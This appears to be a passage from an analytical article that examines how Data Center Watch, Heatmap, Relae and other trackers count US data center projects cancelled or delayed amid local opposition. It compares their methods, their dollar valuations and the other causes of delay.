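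The timing, however, is strange for a count of groups that residents form around local projects. The list grew by 437 in the first quarter of 2026 and by ten in the second. Vila said after the second quarter that new groups "continue to emerge", so perhaps the researchers removed almost as many as they added. Or the first-quarter jump may have come partly from a one-off change in what the researchers searched for or counted. In the first version of its summary for that quarter, Data Center Watch said statewide organisations and national advocacy groups were joining in. Rogelberg mentions a coalition of 500 groups backed by Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP. Adding the members of one coalition of that size could account for the whole increase, and Data Center Watch has never said publicly how it counts coalitions.

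The group counts are harder to compare because the meaning of "active" is unclear. In mid-2025, Data Center Watch counted 188 groups on its list and 53 that were active in the quarter. In 2026, it described all 833 groups as active. If it meant that all of them had campaigned during the quarter, the 833 should be compared with the 53, and growth was far steeper than the table suggests. More likely, 833 is the total number of groups on the list, including some whose campaigns had ended.

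More news coverage could also have raised the counts of both groups and projects. By June 2026 Vila was describing opposition to data centers as "part of a mainstream conversation", and reporters had more reason to attend a rezoning hearing than they did in 2023. The count for 2023, when the tracking began, includes only one project, probably more because few people were looking than because there was little opposition. Searching 2024 again with the methods of 2026 would separate real growth from better detection, but Data Center Watch has not published such a search.

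Petition signatures are an even weaker measure of local opposition, because people can sign a Change.org petition from anywhere. Data Center Watch counted over 235,000 signatures in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, according to TechSpot, one Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000, over a third of all the signatures the researchers counted on that site.

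### What is for sale and what is free

Project-level data now costs money. Data Center Watch listed its report on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. For the second half of that year, it sold an eight-slide overview directly and offered a 36-page "press briefing" with the price available on request. It sold the first report of 2026 in the same two forms. When it announced the second-quarter report in September, it offered it for sale and left the totals out of its own text, although the press headlines listed below included them.

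Selling research is a common way to fund it, and buyers may be able to check every entry. But most people see these totals in news articles and cannot repeat the kind of check that showed Tract's withdrawal of a $14 billion project led to a larger campus nearby. A free list of project names and labels, even without prices, would be enough to settle whether any projects were counted twice.

Data Center Watch has also changed its free summaries after publishing them. It first gave exact numbers of groups for the end of 2025 and for March 2026. In a later version, it says only that the number "more than doubled" and omits the signature count. The project and dollar totals are the same in both versions.

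News reports of the totals often described delayed projects as blocked. The Next Web's headline said opposition had blocked $130 billion of projects, though the article said "blocked or delayed". Three months later, the headline of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, also described the whole of the next total as blocked. The Los Angeles Times instead described the $68 billion as "on hold", as if no project had been cancelled. If the split was the same as in the second quarter of 2025, about a quarter of the $68 billion, or $17 billion, was blocked.

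Another headline for TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* was that opposition "has cost $130 billion in delays and cancellations". But the $130 billion is the projects' announced price, and developers whose projects were only delayed may still spend their part of it.

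## How other trackers count, and whether opposition was the cause

Several other organisations publish figures on cancelled or delayed data centers, and these often seem to contradict Data Center Watch's. Most of the differences arise because the trackers count different things.

Relae, a climate solutions company formerly called Carbon Direct, tracks AI data centers that community opposition has stopped or stalled. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) explains its method, and *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) report its latest quarter. Heatmap, a climate news outlet, counts cancellations that followed local opposition and sells the data through its Heatmap Pro service. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reported Heatmap's 2025 count, and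 Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave its first dollar totals. Industrial Info Resources keeps a database of industrial construction and counts projects whether or not they met opposition. Egan, who writes for its news service, published its totals in April 2026.

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
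| Heatmap | Cancelled after local opposition | 2025 | 25 | Less than about $130 billion |
| Heatmap | Cancelled after local opposition | 2026, to early October | Not stated | At least $260 billion |
| Carbon Direct (now Relae) | AI projects cancelled, withdrawn or stalled by opposition | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Relae | Stopped by opposition | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
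| Industrial Info Resources | Cancelled or on hold, with construction due to start in 2025–2027 | As of April 2026 | 186 | $97.7 billion |

Relae's latest quarter has the same number of projects and the same dollar total as Data Center Watch's first report. This is a coincidence. The first report covered more than two years and consisted mostly of delayed projects, while Relae counted projects stopped within three months. (Johnson's article gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be a slip for billion.)

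Heatmap puts cancellations in the same quarter at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. The Digital Gateway may explain part of the gap. Its last developer pulled out on July 2, so a tracker that used that date would add $24.7 billion to the quarter, while one that used the date of the appeals court's ruling in March would not. Relae also counts only AI data centers, which Gutierrez generally took to mean those of at least 100 megawatts, though smaller projects could hardly account for much of the money.

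### Why 25 and 48 can both be right

Heatmap's 25 cancellations in 2025 and Data Center Watch's 48 projects need not conflict, because the 48 include delays. Vila counts 31 of them as cancelled, so the numbers to compare are 25 and 31. The two trackers were closer in earlier years. Data Center Watch's first report listed six blocked projects. Five ended in 2024, when Heatmap counted six cancellations, and one ended in 2023, when Heatmap counted two. The remaining difference for 2025 could come from permit denials that Heatmap did not attribute to opposition, or from cases that one tracker found and the other missed.

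The dollar figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. Heatmap's totals imply roughly $130 billion of cancellations in the first half of the year. Data Center Watch's two quarterly totals for those months add up to at most $198 billion, including delays. If one-fourth of that was for blocked projects, as in the second quarter of 2025, Data Center Watch found no more than about $50 billion of cancellations. Either a much larger share was blocked in 2026, or Data Center Watch missed many of Heatmap's projects or valued them lower. Heatmap thinks its own figures are probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

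Industrial Info Resources lists almost four times as many projects as Data Center Watch did for 2025, but they average about $525 million each, compared with $3.3 billion. Industrial Info's 32 cancelled or delayed projects in Virginia total $13.8 billion, little more than half of what Data Center Watch recorded for the Digital Gateway alone. Since Industrial Info selects projects by their planned construction start, it may be pricing single buildings or phases where Data Center Watch prices a finished campus.

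### Trackers that share sources

Relae's figures can't independently confirm Data Center Watch's, because Gutierrez started from Data Center Watch's list, which he calls the most comprehensive baseline available. He also used Heatmap's data. His paper gives six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026. These add up to at least 51, more than the 46 projects in his dataset, because the first two numbers are Heatmap's. Heatmap later interviewed Gutierrez and wrote that his research reinforced much of what Heatmap Pro had found, but he had used some of those findings in his research.

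Fortune gives the same two numbers right after Data Center Watch's figures of 48 projects and $156 billion, without attributing them separately, so a reader could easily take them for Data Center Watch's data. Heatmap's own survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media is better evidence, since it seems to be a separate search that found a similar number of cancellations.

At least four of the 16 projects in Data Center Watch's first report are also in Gutierrez's dataset: Tract's withdrawn plan, the project in Peculiar, and Amazon's projects in Warrenton and Manassas. He left out the Cascade Locks project because it ended in 2023. He dates the Pittsylvania County supervisors' rejection of the Balico project to April 15, 2025, just after the first report's research period, which explains why the report did not feature it.

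Unlike Data Center Watch, Gutierrez has a written rule for dollar values. He uses the disclosed investment, or the midpoint if it is a range. If no investment is disclosed, he multiplies the planned capacity by $12 million per megawatt or, if the capacity is unknown, the floor area by $1,750 per square foot. Amazon's Warrenton project, which adds nothing to Data Center Watch's total, comes to $385 million under this rule. In his summary, Gutierrez describes "more than US$170 billion" of cancelled investment, but that figure is the top of his range and includes 14 projects that had only stalled.

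### Other causes of delay

Data Center Watch warned in its first report that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape". It listed regulatory compliance, infrastructure, utility availability, economic incentives and market conditions as other influences. The report's title describes projects as blocked or delayed "amid" opposition, which means only that opposition was present. Exponent raised the same issue soon afterwards, noting that permitting processes or regulatory changes had held up many of the projects. In its summary for late 2025, though, Data Center Watch presented opposition as the cause, writing that "local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data center projects".

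Many data centers run late for reasons unrelated to protest. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the data center projects due worldwide that year could be delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. The reasons included power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had also been late, but Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database. With delays this common, some of the projects on Data Center Watch's list would probably have been late even if nobody had objected.

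Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute Sightline's estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, and argue that most of the capacity came from early announcements of projects that were never going to open in 2026. Their forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Their argument also applies to Data Center Watch's figures. One of their examples of a project that existed mostly as plans is Compass's withdrawn project in Prince William County, which was part of the Digital Gateway.

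They also describe Project Jupiter, where opposition and other obstacles are hard to separate. The project is a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that was to run on its own two gas-fired power systems. The applicant proposed to keep each system just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold at which it would be treated as a major source of pollution. State regulators found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In March 2026, the regulators postponed their decisions from April to July, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to amend its filings.

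Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which would emit far less but still need gas. The State Land Office had already refused the gas pipeline a route across state land, and the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on it. Federal regulators opened a full review in May, and environmental groups asked to take part. Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate to 2029.

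Opponents clearly contributed to the three-month postponement of the air permits. But most of the expected delay comes from the pipeline, which would have needed a route and a historic review even without protests. Data Center Watch could still count the whole project as delayed under its definition.

Gutierrez tries to handle such cases by requiring opposition to be a primary or substantial cause. He excludes projects that failed over financing or a grid connection, even if residents were also protesting. But he includes some projects that developers said they withdrew for business reasons, if he judges that opposition was decisive, so the test still depends on his judgment.

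A formal denial is better evidence than a withdrawal, because a public body made the decision and usually recorded its reasons. Gutierrez found seven denials, three zoning bans and 20 withdrawals between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. According to McLaren, Relae counted seven denials, four zoning bans and only five withdrawals in the third quarter of 2026. If Relae's counting rules stayed the same, there is now stronger evidence that local governments stopped these projects, rather than developers quietly dropping weak ones.

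### What developers would have built anyway

Opposition can stop a project that would have failed anyway. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expected only about 10% of the projects under way to be completed, according to Gizmodo's account of Heatmap's research. This is one person's forecast, not a measured completion rate, but if it is even roughly right, most of the blocked projects would have failed sooner or later. Heatmap estimated in January that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition are eventually cancelled. If uncontested projects fail just as often, that figure doesn't show that opposition makes cancellation more likely.

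Texas has some of the clearest evidence of speculation. By April 2026, its grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large loads, mostly data centers. The grid's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the requested load to be "phantom" demand. Speculative filings slowed after a state law required applicants to provide documents showing that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study.

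Contested projects may be more serious than the average announcement, though, since a developer usually needs a site and an application before a hearing can take place. Demand is also strong. Vincent (2026), using market data from the property firm CBRE, reports a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main markets in the first half of 2026, so a data center blocked in one of those markets would probably have found a tenant.

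The developer may also build somewhere else, as Tract did in Arizona. In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, Professor Aldrich says that developers who face organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." In Tucson, Amazon's cloud division left Project Blue while the city was considering it, but the project moved forward under the county. In San Marcos, Texas, the city council rejected a $1.5 billion data center in February 2026. Two months later, the county approved a different developer's San Marcos project, worth over $10 billion.

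Some projects are only scaled back. In East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, a developer proposed 1.7 million square feet and later moved ahead with 1.5 million. Gutierrez values the case by the original floor area, at almost $3 billion. At the same rate per square foot, the 200,000 square feet that were cut would be worth $350 million.

A local rejection may not stop construction on the original site. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and that construction began weeks later. If Data Center Watch had recorded the rejection as a permit denial, its rule for revived projects would have kept the $16 billion in the headline total as delayed, even after construction began.

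These counts would also leave out sites that companies abandon without an announcement. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that hyperscalers hold land in many places and often do this. Companies presumably abandon some of these sites because they expect opposition.

### Compared with everything planned

In January 2026, activists or residents were contesting 99 of 770 planned US data centers (13%), according to Heatmap's figures in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. If 40% of the contested projects were eventually cancelled, opposition would stop about 5% of all planned projects.

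Industrial Info Resources' count gave a similar share a month earlier, although it also includes delays and covers all causes. In December 2025, Egan reported 112 cancelled or delayed projects worth $58 billion, alongside 1,697 active ones worth slightly over $1 trillion with the same range of construction dates. The cancelled or delayed projects were about 6% of the combined number and 5% of the value. By April, their number had risen to 186, or about 10% of the total if the number of active projects had not changed. In its October 2026 article *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, the firm accepts that the delays and moratoria are real but says they are "not the whole story".

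These shares are meaningful because both figures in each come from the same database. Heatmap, by contrast, compares its $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone, and suggests that opposition is taking "a meaningful bite" out of the boom. But developers would have spent the $260 billion over many years.

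Dividing blocked dollars by planned gigawatts is worse, because a gigawatt has no fixed price. The Powhatan project in Data Center Watch's first report comes to $10 million per megawatt. Balico's plan in Pittsylvania County comes to about $2.5 million per megawatt, because its 3,500 megawatts are a gas plant's output, not the data center's load. The $68 billion that Data Center Watch reported for the second quarter of 2026 would be 6.8 gigawatts at the first price and 27 at the second. Published prices also differ in whether they include land, power equipment and computers.

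Using gigawatts throughout avoids the conversion, but the result still depends on what is compared. The 25 projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is less than half a percent of the large loads waiting for a grid connection in the United States, which Knuhtsen and colleagues put at over a terawatt. It is also about four-fifths of the nearly six gigawatts that Sightline recorded as coming online that year. The first comparison makes opposition look trivial because most of the queue will never be built, while the second makes it look very large because it compares proposed projects with finished ones.
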